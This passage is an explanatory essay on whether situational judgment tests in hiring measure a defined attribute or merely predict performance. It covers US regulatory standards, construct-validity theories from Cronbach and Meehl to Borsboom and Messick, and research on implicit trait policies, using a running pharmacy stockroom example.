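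Employers kept using assessment centres anyway because the overall ratings predicted performance. The 2022 estimate of their validity is .29. Kuncel and Sackett later showed that the problem was less severe than it had seemed, since much of the exercise-specific variation averages out when assessors combine several exercises. But most of what remains is a general impression of the candidate, not a profile of separate dimensions. A manager could reasonably use the overall rating to choose whom to promote, but shouldn't use the dimension ratings to tell a candidate to work on planning.

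### What American regulators accept

American regulators have long allowed employers to defend a test with evidence of prediction alone. The main document is the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, employers are expected to provide evidence for a selection method when it has adverse impact, which usually means one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

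An employer can then offer a criterion-related study that shows scores correlate with important parts of job performance. The correlation must be statistically significant, but there is no minimum size. With 1,000 employees, a correlation of about .06 would pass. But the agencies say they will look closely at a low correlation from a large sample if the test has a large adverse impact.

The employer can also defend a test by showing that it measures a construct the job requires, but this is harder. The employer has to define the construct, show that the test measures it, and support its link to the work with at least one criterion-related study, either its own or one from a comparable job elsewhere. These rules therefore require evidence of a correlation even when the employer relies on a construct, though a correlation can be enough by itself.

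A third option is content evidence, which shows that the test is a representative sample of the job. This is Wernimont and Campbell's idea in regulatory form. But the Guidelines don't accept content evidence for tests presented as measures of traits or constructs, and they list "judgment" as an example, along with leadership and common sense. So a developer who says that a situational judgment test measures judgment can't defend it by showing that it resembles the work.

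The Guidelines may not last much longer. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The dispute is about disparate impact, the doctrine that an employer can break the law by using a test that disadvantages a group, even without intending to discriminate. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, has since removed the Guidelines from its hiring rules but still requires selection methods to be job-related.

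The EEOC has also proposed to rescind the Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and the EEOC seems not to have issued a final rule by early December. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that employers will remain liable for disparate impact even if the Guidelines are rescinded. Experts whom Maurer (2026) interviewed for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* advise employers to keep doing validation studies.

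The Justice Department would require much less evidence than the Guidelines do. According to an analysis on Mondaq, its framework presumes that aptitude tests are job-related and would hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former leaders of the enforcement agencies dispute that standard. The law decides when an employer is liable for discrimination, so a regulator's willingness to accept a correlation of .06 gives little reason to think the test is good.

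### What prediction alone supports

If a study has shown that scores predict performance, and the employer keeps testing similar applicants in the same way for the same job, then hiring high scorers will on average bring in better workers. This is true even if the test measures no coherent construct and, as the better biodata keys show, even if it doesn't resemble the job. An employer who refuses to use the scores until someone explains them still has to fill the posts, and may fall back on a method that predicts less well.

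Employers need more than a correlation for several other tasks. Suppose the stockroom questions leak onto the internet and the pharmacy needs new ones. With a purely empirical key, it can't know which new questions will work until it has collected outcomes for another large group of employees. If the old questions worked because they sampled common situations in the stockroom, the developer can go back to the job and write more. A new employer with no performance records can justify a test only by its resemblance to the job or by studies done elsewhere.

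An employer who relies on someone else's study also needs the job studied to resemble the one being filled. The Guidelines require the employer to show that workers in both jobs perform substantially the same major work behaviours. A correlation found among hospital pharmacy staff gives little reason to expect the same test to work for firefighters, unless there is reason to think the same answers go with good performance in both jobs.

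But any two tasks are alike in some ways and different in others, so a developer has to choose which features of the job a test should copy. The sewing tests copied the materials and movements of shirt-making and still failed to predict earnings, perhaps because operators earned more by keeping up their pace all day, which a test lasting a few minutes could not measure. To choose the features, a developer needs some idea of what makes people differ on the job. That idea can be modest and need not involve a named trait, but it is more theory than Wernimont and Campbell's slogan about past performance seems to require.

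Situational judgment tests are also rather weak samples of behavior on the job, because they only sample what people pick from a list. Tom can choose "stay and count the delivery" in ten seconds at a desk, but staying would take forty minutes of his evening. Lievens and Motowidlo report that people often pick the same answers when the situation is deleted from the question. The argument from resemblance is therefore much stronger for a test in which a mechanic repairs a real gearbox than for a written test about repairing one.

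The case for situational judgment tests therefore rests mostly on the correlation. That correlation was measured mostly in people already in the job, so an employer who relies on it to choose among applicants is assuming that applicants and current employees answer in much the same way.

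## The case that a score must stand for a defined attribute

The pharmacy can use a correlation to learn how its high scorers do on average, but not what a score means. Construct-validity theorists think this matters because managers usually infer something about the person from a score. The theorists disagree about what would justify that inference.

Suppose the pharmacy's test has 15 items like the one about the uncounted delivery. Candidates pick the best and worst options in each and get a point for every pick that matches the experts', so the top score is 30. Applicants average 18, with a standard deviation of 4, and Priya scores 24. If the test correlates .26 with job performance, the average for situational judgment tests, applicants with her score should perform about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. About two thirds of them should perform better than the average applicant.

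The manager can use that forecast without any opinion about what Priya is like. A manager who concludes from the score of 24 that she has good judgment or is conscientious makes a further claim that the forecast does not include.

### Meaning from a network of expected relations

According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, by the 1920s psychologists described a test as valid for any criterion it estimated accurately. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that this definition was too narrow for tests that people interpret as measures of an attribute.

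Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs just the correlation and a description of the study. Asking for another interpretation of the result would make no sense, because nobody has interpreted it. Once someone says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the question makes sense, since the test might measure academic ambition instead.

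To choose between anxiety and ambition, researchers must work out what else should be true of anxious people. In the example, scores also correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and .55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking. If the test measured ambition, scores might correlate with social class or career aims, but they hardly do. Cronbach and Meehl called a set of expected relations like this a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. It links constructs to each other and to things people can observe, and a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network.

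Cronbach and Meehl's best example of what a construct adds is a scale from the MMPI called Psychopathic Deviate. Its developers keyed it on hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later researchers found raised scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, high school dropouts, and nurses whose supervisors judged them unafraid of mental patients. No single criterion covers all these groups, but Cronbach and Meehl thought any clinician who knew the test could have guessed the results from a rough idea of what the scale measured. The example would be stronger evidence if someone had recorded clinicians' guesses before each study.

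Suppose the test's developer tells the pharmacy that a 24 shows Priya is conscientious. High scorers should then do well on conscientiousness questionnaires, make fewer stock errors and miss fewer shifts, and scores should correlate less with agreeableness than with conscientiousness. Would-do tests don't fit this pattern on average, because their scores correlate with agreeableness at least as strongly as with conscientiousness. A particular test might fit better, but by Cronbach and Meehl's standard, the pharmacy should not report the 24 as a conscientiousness score until the developer shows that this test does.

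They also showed how to put rough limits on such a claim. If a developer defines good judgment as separate from cognitive ability, the correlation of .35 between should-do tests and cognitive ability means at least 12% of the variation in scores (.35 squared) has nothing to do with good judgment.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret. If high scorers make as many stock errors as everyone else, the test may not measure conscientiousness, conscientious people may not make fewer errors, or the study may have been flawed. Cronbach and Meehl allowed researchers to change the theory instead of the test, but then required them to collect new data; otherwise, a developer could explain away any result.

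Cronbach and Meehl counted construct validity as one of four kinds of validity and said they were not ranking it above the others. In *Objective Tests as Instruments of Psychological Theory* (1957), Jane Loevinger argued that from a scientific point of view construct validity is the whole of validity, because the other kinds are ad hoc. A test's correlation differs for every outcome at every employer, and a list of those correlations adds nothing to what psychologists know about people. She compared such testing to the rules for boiling an egg, which contribute nothing to chemistry, and she thought psychologists faced few decisions that simple. On her view, if the pharmacy has only a correlation, Priya's 24 is a fact about one pharmacy's ratings.

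The pharmacy could fairly reply that it only needs a practical rule for choosing workers. Hiring for the same stockroom every year with the same test is about as close as testing gets to a case where such a rule is enough. Loevinger's argument is much stronger against a researcher who wants to learn something from the test, or a clinician who has to answer a different question about each patient.

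### An attribute that causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand.

Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, contains an earlier version of this argument. In it, he objected that psychologists have no nomological networks detailed enough to single out one construct. "Whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime" describes intelligence, but it could also describe years of schooling. He thought "nomological sketchwork" described what they have more accurately. He also objected that a test could fit its network perfectly even if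 the attribute didn't exist, and he couldn't see how a test could measure an attitude if there were no attitudes.

He objected even more strongly to the idea that validity is a correlation. Height and weight correlate about .80, far more than any hiring test correlates with job performance, but weighing people does not measure their height. A correlation also depends on who is in the sample. If all the rods in a sample are the same length, a metre stick's readings have no correlation with length, even though every reading is correct. The pharmacy has the same problem because range restriction shrinks the correlation among the people it hires, even though the test is the same.

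The definition concerns differences between people, so nobody has to show that some quantity of carefulness inside Priya made her choose option A. The attribute also needn't be the only cause of the differences in scores, so a test that mixes several attributes could be valid for each of them, provided they exist. But the manager couldn't learn much about Priya from such a test, because she might have scored 24 by being careful, clever or a bit of both.

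Requiring a score to stand for a defined attribute rules out some labels. People often pick the same answers to an item when the situation is deleted. When they do, differences in how well they read situations can't produce the differences in their answers, so the item is not a valid measure of *situational* judgment, however well it predicts.

Borsboom and colleagues wanted researchers to stop collecting correlations with other attributes and instead study how the attribute being tested affects the answers. Cronbach and Meehl had already recommended a similar approach, watching people take the test. If students get mathematics questions wrong because they misread them, a low score reflects misreading rather than weak mathematics. The pharmacy could ask applicants to talk through their choices. Some high scorers might say they pictured the night team opening an uncounted box. Others might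 say they always pick the option where somebody stays late because employers like to hear that.

### Irrelevant causes and unfair ones

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, developed the most influential theory of validity of the late twentieth century in a 1989 chapter and restated it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He defined validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the ways people interpret scores and act on them.

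Messick warned test developers about two main faults. A test can leave out part of the attribute, as a test of care with medicines would if it had no items about controlled drugs. He called this construct underrepresentation. Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the attribute, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. If each stockroom scenario runs to half a page, an applicant who reads English slowly might score 20 despite having judgment as good as Priya's. And Priya might owe a few of her 24 points to having seen similar questions before. Messick would accept the 24 as a measure of judgment only after the pharmacy had looked for explanations like these and found them unlikely.

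He conceded to people who care only about prediction that if a job also requires reading, differences in reading ability help the forecast and count as relevant. Stockroom workers do have to read labels, but it is less clear that they have to read half a page about a colleague's lapse under time pressure.

Experimental evidence suggests that reading can make a big difference to scores. Chan and Schmitt (1997), in *Video-Based Versus Paper-and-Pencil Method of Assessment in Situational Judgment Tests*, gave 241 American students the same test either on paper or as a video. White students scored about 0.95 standard deviations higher than Black students on paper but only about 0.21 higher on video, and differences in reading comprehension explained part of the change. This was one test taken by students with no job at stake, and the average gap on such tests is 0.38. Still, an employer using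 the paper version would have turned away many Black applicants partly because of the format. Video tests also tend to predict better, so an employer could remove the reading without losing predictive accuracy.

A correlation can arise entirely from a difference between groups. Suppose half the applicants grew up in the area, and these locals average one standard deviation higher both on the test and in their supervisors' ratings. Within each group, scores are unrelated to ratings. Across all applicants, the correlation is still .20, which is also the average observed correlation for situational judgment tests, but an employer that relied on it would be selecting people for being local.

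Differences between Black and White test-takers are too small to explain much of the actual correlation between scores and ratings. If the two groups were equal in size and differed by 0.38 on both the test and the ratings, those differences would produce a correlation of only about .03. An employer can also check for the problem without a theory of what the test measures, by computing the correlation within each group and seeing whether people with the same score later get the same ratings across groups. That check helps only if the ratings are fair. It also wouldn't have caught the effect of reading within a group where slow readers get worse ratings for an unrelated reason, such as having less schooling.

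Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity, the part of his theory that critics like least. When a group did badly on a test, he regarded the harm as a fault in the measurement only if the low scores arose because the test contained something irrelevant or left out something the group was good at. If the scores were accurate, he regarded the harm as a problem of social policy. Borsboom thought that the concept of validity had taken on too many issues like these to be workable and should be about measurement alone. Messick argued that judgments about validity had always involved values and that he had only made those values explicit.

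### Explanation, comparison and accumulation

Even if a correlation is fair, it doesn't explain why high scorers do better. The industrial psychologist Frank Landy made this point in 2007 with the phrase "psychometric alchemy". Some alchemists' recipes produced good dyes and alloys, although the alchemists couldn't correctly explain why. Similarly, situational judgment tests seemed to offer employers decent prediction, smaller gaps between groups and questions that applicants found reasonable, but nobody could say why they worked.

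A test that predicts well can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. Cronbach and Meehl themselves describe an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the score on a block test predicts something the employer does care about. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But chemists knew what was in aspirin and could make the same compound each time, whereas a test developer who doesn't know which features of a test matter can't be sure of including them in the next one.

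People also make the opposite mistake of treating successful prediction as proof of an explanation. *Prediction and Validity* warns that researchers often claim construct validity because a score predicts some criterion, even though a score can be a useful predictor without measuring what its name suggests. If the pharmacy called its test a measure of integrity, a correlation of .26 with performance would not show that the test measured integrity.

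In their 2006 chapter *Situational Judgment Tests: Method or Construct?*, Neal Schmitt and David Chan asked whether situational judgment is a construct, meaning an attribute in its own right, or the tests are only a method of measuring other attributes. If it is a construct, a test for nurses and a test for soldiers should measure much the same thing, so people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. There is no reason to expect this if the tests are only a method. Schmitt and Chan compared them to interviews, a method that tends to pick up certain attributes whatever the topic. An interviewer who asks about plumbing, for example, will also notice how well the plumber talks. They suggested that situational judgment tests may likewise lend themselves to measuring certain attributes, such as adaptability, whatever the developer had in mind. If they are right, knowing that someone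 scored 24 on a situational judgment test is like knowing that they did well in an interview, which is informative but hard to interpret without knowing what the questions were about.

The distinction also affects how people compare hiring tools. Sackett and colleagues' ranking puts structured interviews (.42), which are a method, above cognitive ability (.31), which is a construct that an interview could also test. Arthur and Villado (2008), in *The importance of distinguishing between constructs and methods when comparing predictors*, argue that the results of such comparisons are uninterpretable. Suppose an interview about teamwork predicts performance better than a written test of carefulness. Interviews may be the better method, or teamwork may matter more in that job. To find out, a researcher would have to measure the same attribute in both formats, or use the same format for both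 attributes.

Psychologists largely accept the point. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on Sackett and colleagues' work, says that the field has internalised the difference between methods and constructs. But an employer choosing between two finished products can ignore that distinction. If one vendor's interview has predicted performance better than another vendor's test among applicants like the employer's own, the employer has a reason to buy the interview, whatever explains its better predictions. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that interviews in general predict performance better than tests.

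Results are also hard to combine when nobody knows what the tests measure. Validities vary widely, and if researchers knew the attribute behind each test, they might find that tests of one attribute have mostly high validities and tests of another mostly low ones. Too many studies omit the attribute for anyone to sort them properly. An employer can therefore use decades of results to estimate roughly how valid situational judgment tests are in general, but can learn much less about the particular test it uses.

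Researchers can still build up some knowledge without a defined attribute by grouping tests by visible features, such as should-do or would-do instructions, video or paper, and whether the developer began with an analysis of the job. Some of these groupings seem to predict which tests work better. *Current Directions in Personnel Selection Research* describes a broad shift from simply maximising prediction towards understanding constructs, so most researchers evidently don't think such groupings are enough.

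Situational judgment tests are not unusual in falling short of this standard. Schimmack points out in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a nomological network, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Schimmack takes this as a reason to do that testing, but it is also a reason not to assume that a test named after a trait has the defined meaning that a situational judgment test lacks.

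### The word "valid" and the decision to use a test

Michael Kane suggested a way to decide how much evidence a test user needs. In *An Argument-Based Approach to Validity* (1992) and later work, he asked users to write out the steps that lead from a person's answers to a conclusion or decision, and then to support the steps that someone might reasonably doubt. A modest claim needs little support and an ambitious one needs a lot. For Priya's 24, the claims might look like this:

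| Claim | What the pharmacy has to show |
| --- | --- |
| Priya matched the experts on 24 of 30 choices | Someone scored her answers correctly |
| She would get about 22 on a second version | How closely scores on the two versions agree |
| Applicants who score 24 tend to do better than average | A study of similar applicants in this job |
| Priya is conscientious | Evidence that conscientiousness explains the scores |
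| The pharmacy should hire her ahead of Tom | The forecast, and that the test is fair and better than the alternatives |

The 22 is lower than her actual score because people who do very well have usually been a bit lucky. If scores from two sittings correlate at .61, as in the studies that Sullivan and colleagues cite, someone who scores 6 points above average should expect to score a little under 4 points above average next time.

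Under Kane's approach, the pharmacy can base the decision in the last row on the forecast without claiming that Priya is conscientious, but then it mustn't describe her as conscientious in her personnel file.

Messick thought the approach was helpful but worried that a user might leave a step out. Kane's own example was a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus. He listed seven assumptions behind it but left out one that a total score implies, that strength in some algebra skills makes up for weakness in others. The pharmacy makes the same assumption about Priya. She lost 6 points, and if all of them were on items about controlled drugs, her total of 24 would be badly misleading.

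Ebel (1961), in *Must All Tests Be Valid?*, doubted that every test needs validating against something beyond itself. Sometimes a test is the best available definition of what it measures, so there is nothing better to check it against. A separate rating of someone's typing, for example, would probably be less accurate than a typing test. Ebel also distrusted the criteria that developers chose. In a passage that *Validity by Numbers vs. Validity by Theory* reprints, he called their willingness to accept almost any convenient numbers "one of the scandals of psychometry". Borrowing an image from the psychologist Thorndike, he compared this to checking measurements of a lightning bolt's voltage against the loudness of the thunder.

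Ebel's exemption would cover a situational judgment test if the pharmacy had a written rule for each situation and wanted to know whether applicants had learned the rules. A score of 24 would then mean that Priya knew most of them. The exemption doesn't cover the usual test, which is scored by agreement with a panel of experts, because no employer wants that agreement for its own sake.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "validity" means. Hood (2009) explains in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* that Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of measuring instruments, while Messick treats it as a property of the inferences people draw. A test could fail Borsboom's definition even if the inference "applicants who score 24 tend to do better" was sound. In *The end of construct validity*, Borsboom and his co-authors object that if validity belongs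 to interpretations, then even the interpretation that a test measures nothing could have high construct validity, which they regard as absurd. But for many situational judgment tests, "this measures no single thing, and it predicts performance" may be the best-supported interpretation.

Borsboom's definition also allows people to use a test that merely predicts. He jokes that a well-known intelligence test comes in a big, heavy box that would be useful for hitting people, and that this has no bearing on whether the test is valid. An invalid measure can also be useful. A tailor with nothing else could use a bathroom scale to guess which customers need longer trousers, even though the scale is not a valid measure of height.

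Messick's disagreement is about how scores are used as well as about words. He thought every use of scores should rest on evidence about what they mean, and that a correlation with a criterion was not enough. Suppose Tom scores 14 and asks why he didn't get the job. The pharmacy can truthfully tell him that applicants with his score tend to do worse, but it can't tell him that he lacks judgment or what to work on before he applies again. Messick would want the pharmacy to have made sure that Tom's score wasn't low because of something the job doesn't require. That seems reasonable, and the pharmacy could do much of it by studying the job and how applicants arrive at their answers, without naming what the test measures.

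## The proposal that the tests measure general knowledge of effective behaviour

Lievens and Motowidlo think psychologists have misidentified what situational judgment tests measure. On their account, the tests measure what people know about how to behave effectively at work, not their judgment of situations or, directly, their personality or cognitive ability. If they are right, the pharmacy could tell Tom that his score of 14 means he doesn't know which kinds of behaviour tend to work.

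Lievens and Motowidlo divide this knowledge into two parts. Job-specific knowledge, such as which medicines in a stockroom need a second signature, can be learned only by doing that job or a similar one. General domain knowledge is knowledge of which traits are useful to express at work. People acquire it before they start a job, from parents, school and the rest of life. Priya may have learned long before she saw a stockroom that leaving a problem for other people to discover usually ends badly.

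In 2010, Motowidlo and Beier split one test's scores into a part that drew heavily on general knowledge and another that drew heavily on job-specific knowledge. The two parts predicted job performance about equally well. People with no experience of the job also produced a scoring key much like the experts'. Both results suggest that an employer could use such a test on applicants who have never done the work.

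### From effectiveness ratings to a trait policy

Motowidlo and two colleagues had introduced the central idea, the implicit trait policy, in 2006. It is the weight a person gives to a trait when judging how effective an action is. Someone who consistently rates kind actions as effective and unkind ones as ineffective has a strong policy for agreeableness, even if they have never put it into words.

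Researchers need two sets of ratings to measure a policy. Candidates rate how effective each option is, as they would on an ordinary test. Psychologists or other judges separately rate how much of a trait each option expresses. A candidate's policy score is the correlation between their effectiveness ratings and the judges' trait ratings. The table adds invented trait ratings, from 1 to 7, to the stockroom item.

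| Option | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Experts' effectiveness rating | Priya | Tom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Count it | 7 | 4 | 6.1 | 7 | 4 |
| B. Tell the night team | 6 | 5 | 5.2 | 5 | 6 |
| C. Report the colleague | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 5 | 2 |
| D. Wait until morning | 2 | 6 | 2.3 | 2 | 5 |

Priya's ratings correlate .93 with the conscientiousness column and −.45 with the agreeableness column. Tom's correlate .11 with conscientiousness and .90 with agreeableness, so he seems to judge an action mainly by how gently it treats the colleague. A real test would use options from many items, because four ratings are far too few to reveal anyone's policy.

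The experts' ratings correlate .99 with conscientiousness and −.04 with agreeableness, so in this situation conscientious actions work and agreeable ones have no advantage. Tom's policy favours agreeable actions, which is wrong here, so it isn't knowledge. The same policy might earn him full marks on an item about calming an upset patient.

The theory treats traits and ability as causes of the knowledge. Agreeable people are more likely to know that agreeable behaviour works in the situations where it does, and clever people may pick up all kinds of knowledge faster. Scores should therefore correlate with traits, but only moderately. The correlation of .37 between would-do tests and agreeableness is about what one might expect if agreeableness is one of several causes of what the tests measure. Similarly, a French vocabulary test measures vocabulary even though its scores correlate with having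 French parents.

The theory might also explain the part of the tests' validity that overlap with ability and personality didn't seem to explain. Knowing which behaviour is effective could help people do their jobs, even if measures of ability and personality don't fully capture that knowledge.

A study of medical students by Kell and colleagues (2014) fits this account fairly well. They tested prosocial knowledge, meaning knowledge of how well helpful behaviour works. Scores correlated .31 with self-rated agreeableness, .20 with clinical skill in a role play and .22 with clinical performance in primary care, but only .04 with verbal reasoning and .03 with grades. However, medical schools select students for ability, and that restriction of range would shrink the last two correlations whatever the test measured.

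The results also don't show that the students' scores reflect knowledge. A student might rate helpful actions highly because they like helpful people or want to look nice. Lievens and Motowidlo concede in a footnote that general domain knowledge resembles social desirability, since both involve knowing which actions count as desirable.

Knowledge is harder to tell from attitude in other studies. In 2008, Motowidlo and Peterson found that prison inmates favoured agreeable behaviour more strongly than prison officers did when both judged how officers should behave. Inmates may know something about handling inmates that officers don't, or they may just prefer being treated kindly. To decide which, a researcher would need to know how well agreeable officers perform.

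### Answering without the situation

The most striking evidence for general knowledge comes from experiments in which people answered the questions without reading about the situation. In 2015, Krumm and colleagues gave some people a full teamwork test and others only its response options. According to Lievens and Motowidlo, removing the situation made no difference to the number of correct answers on 71% of the items. A second study used ten items each on teamwork, integrity and pilots' judgment, and even on the aviation test people solved 43% of the items without the situation. When Krumm's team asked people to think aloud, those who did well without the situations relied on general rules about what works.

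*Is it all in the eye of the beholder?* (Freudenstein, Schäpers and colleagues, 2020), which Krumm co-wrote, reports the same two percentages differently. The situation made no significant difference for 43% of all the items by the usual statistical test, and for 71% by a stricter test that corrects for checking many items at once. On this reading, the second figure is higher partly because the stricter test requires stronger evidence to count a difference as real.

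People can answer many items from general knowledge, but the situations also affect their scores. The two groups' total scores on the teamwork test differed by about 3 points out of 30. On the pharmacy's test, which has a standard deviation of 4, losing 3 points would move an average applicant down to about the 23rd percentile.

Krumm's experiments measured how hard the items were without the situations, not whether the scores still predicted anything. Freudenstein and colleagues cite a later study by Schäpers and others that found only small differences in validity between tests with and without the situations. This supports the general knowledge proposal better than Krumm's results do, because removing the situation could leave an item equally easy but change what it measures.

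Lievens and Motowidlo's article appeared in 2016 with replies from other psychologists, several of whom argued that the situation matters. (Borneman's defence of criterion-centred tests came from the same exchange.) Melchers and Kleinmann, among others, argued that people can work out the situation from the options. In the stockroom item, for example, people could infer most of the situation from option B alone, "Tell the night team that nobody has counted the delivery".

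Freudenstein and colleagues tested this idea with 727 people. Some saw whole items, and others saw only the options. After each item, participants rated the situation on eight features, such as whether work had to be done or whether somebody was being deceived. For eight of the nine items analysed, the relation between these ratings and people's answers did not differ detectably between the two groups. People evidently infer something about the situation from the options alone, so deleting the description doesn't produce a test free of context. But general knowledge could still explain the answers, since people need some idea of what is going on before they can apply a general rule to it.

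In another study, the team tested whether people's impressions of the situations predicted how colleagues and friends rated those people. Among the 125 people with such ratings, the impressions explained an extra 6% to 10% of the variance on average, depending on the outcome. This is weak evidence, because in a sample of that size, eight features unrelated to the outcome would be expected to explain about 6.5% by chance.

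There is better evidence that reading a situation well is useful. In *Putting Judging Situations Into Situational Judgment Tests*, Rockstuhl, Ang and colleagues (2015) first asked 12 international managers to think aloud about videos of encounters between people from different cultures. About 82% of the managers' judgments about the situations concerned what the people in them intended, felt or thought. The team then showed seven such videos to 132 final-year students in Singapore. For each video, the students wrote down what the people in it were thinking, feeling and intending, and what they themselves would do next. Trained raters scored the answers, and teammates rated the students after a three-month project.

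| Score | Correlation with task performance | Correlation with helping teammates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging the situation | .40 | .38 |
| Choosing a response | .44 | .28 |

Students' judgments of the situation explained 4% of the variance in each outcome beyond what their chosen responses, ability, personality and experience explained. For task performance, this raised the multiple correlation from about .57 to .60. Rockstuhl and colleagues found similar results in a sample of working adults.

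Lievens and Motowidlo take this study as support for their view, because ordinary tests include only questions about responses and leave out a skill that matters. If they are right, "situational judgment test" is a misleading name. But the two scores correlated .48, so the chosen responses probably reflect some of the same skill. The study also used situations in which it is easy to misread people, whereas a stockroom worker who finds an uncounted delivery has less to interpret.

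### Trouble separating one construct from another

McDaniel, List and Kepes (2016) agreed in *The “Hot Mess” of Situational Judgment Test Construct Validity and Other Issues* that Lievens and Motowidlo's strategy deserved serious consideration, but they were less optimistic about the tests' construct validity.

One of their objections is that a single item, like the one about the stockroom, often mixes unrelated attributes, so a developer can't separate them by sorting the items into different scales.

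They also object that scales intended for different attributes fail to separate. Guenole and colleagues write that when researchers run a factor analysis, the strongest factor usually explains little of the variance, or items that should belong to one factor turn out to be related to several. Guenole's team quote Chan and Schmitt's explanation that if a job requires several qualities at once, test items based on situations sampled from that job will too.

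These two objections apply mainly to tests built in the old way, and Lievens and Motowidlo want developers to build tests differently. McDaniel and colleagues' third objection also applies to the new tests. Lievens and Motowidlo allow a test to target a compound trait, such as "conscientiousness/integrity/reliability/rule compliance" for security guards. But a guard could follow every rule and still keep turning up late, so a middling score would not show which quality the guard lacked. An employer might be happy to select for this combination of qualities, but it isn't a clear construct just because it has a name.

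If trait policies are real and Tom has a strong one for agreeableness, it should show up on any test with options that vary in agreeableness. Freudenstein (2020), in *Underlying Psychological Processes of Situational Judgment Tests*, reports a study in which 339 people took four tests and were scored on their policies for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Scores for the same trait on different tests correlated .30 on average, and scores for different traits correlated .21. So someone's agreeableness score on one test predicted their agreeableness score on another only slightly better than it predicted their conscientiousness score.

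All of these correlations are low partly because the scores were unreliable. But even after allowing for random error, the agreeableness measures shared only 14% of their variance with the test used as the standard of comparison, so most of what they picked up was specific to those measures. The conscientiousness measures shared 41%.

One result did favour the knowledge interpretation. If people believed that, say, conscientious behaviour always works, they would rate conscientious options highly even where such behaviour is a mistake, and they mostly didn't. Options on which the trait and the effective action coincided had an average loading of .39 on the policy factor, compared with .14 for the other options. The loading measures how closely an option tracked the factor. People seem to have had some idea of when a trait is effective, which makes their ratings look more like knowledge than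 a general liking for the trait.

The same work also weakens some of the earlier evidence. Motowidlo and Beier had found correlations of .61 to .71 between people's policy scores and their ordinary scores on the same test, which suggested that policies largely explain performance. But both scores came from the same answers, marked with two different keys. If the keys are similar, the scores must be too, whatever the candidates were thinking. In the stockroom item, the experts' ratings and the conscientiousness ratings are nearly interchangeable, so anyone who did well by one would do well by the other. Freudenstein simulated thousands of sets of answers and concluded that the high correlations were an artefact of the similar keys.

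Freudenstein, Mussel and Krumm published the study as *On the Construct-Related Validity of Implicit Trait Policies* (2023) and concluded that the measures they had examined lack construct validity. They didn't reject the theory. Only one of the four tests had been built to measure trait policies, and they used no single-response tests, which may measure them better. But Motowidlo, Lievens and Ghosh (2018) compared prosocial policies across four tests and found correlations of only .22 to .46. Scores that depend so much on the choice of test are hard to reconcile with the proposal that they reflect general domain knowledge.

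Research on the internal structure of ordinary tests gives the theory mixed support. In 2017, Jackson and colleagues reported that scores mostly reflect overall differences between candidates, with little due to particular situations or to the separate dimensions the tests were meant to measure. We would expect this if people differ in some general knowledge of how to behave, but not if they hold distinct policies for distinct traits. However, Westring and colleagues had found in 2009 that differences specific to situations greatly outweighed those due to traits. The results may differ so much partly because the quirks of single items tend to average out in a total score.

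### How well tests built around a construct predict

Lievens and Motowidlo propose that a developer choose the trait before writing any items. The developer uses a study of the job to identify which trait matters, then writes options that are either effective and high in the trait or ineffective and low in it. One group of judges rates the options for effectiveness and another rates them for the trait. The developer drops or rewrites options on which the two sets of ratings disagree. By this standard, the stockroom item could go into a test of knowledge about conscientiousness, but not one about agreeableness.

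This method can make it easier for candidates to guess what the employer wants, for example when an item's options run from very conscientious to very careless. Guenole and colleagues expect that developers will struggle to make the different levels look equally attractive, and Lievens and Motowidlo accept that such tests might be easier to fake or to coach people for. Guenole and colleagues also suspect that developers will often have to adjust the scoring key using data, because current theory isn't good enough to determine the right one. Developers who want to start from a construct may therefore still end up using part of the empirical approach.

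A recent example is the test of cooperativeness in Wang, Oostrom and Schollaert's *The importance of situation evaluation and the ability to identify criteria* (2023). They gave it to 136 master's students and 154 employees of a public organisation in China, then collected ratings from leaders and teammates. Their regression results imply that the test alone correlated about .30 to .35 with the ratings. Asking people which detail of each situation mattered most improved prediction further, as the work of Rockstuhl's team would suggest.

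Two tests built around a construct did less well in Freudenstein and colleagues' study of 125 people who were rated by others. The table compares these tests with the averages for single-response and ordinary tests, before any correction for unreliable ratings.

| Test | Outcome | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperativeness | Ratings by leaders and teammates | about .30 to .35 |
| Prosocial knowledge | Clinical performance in primary care | .22 |
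| Personal initiative | Ratings of initiative by colleagues and friends | .18 |
| Self-consciousness | Ratings of self-consciousness by colleagues and friends | .02 |
| Single-response tests, average | Job performance | .18 |
| Ordinary situational judgment tests, average | Job performance | .20 |

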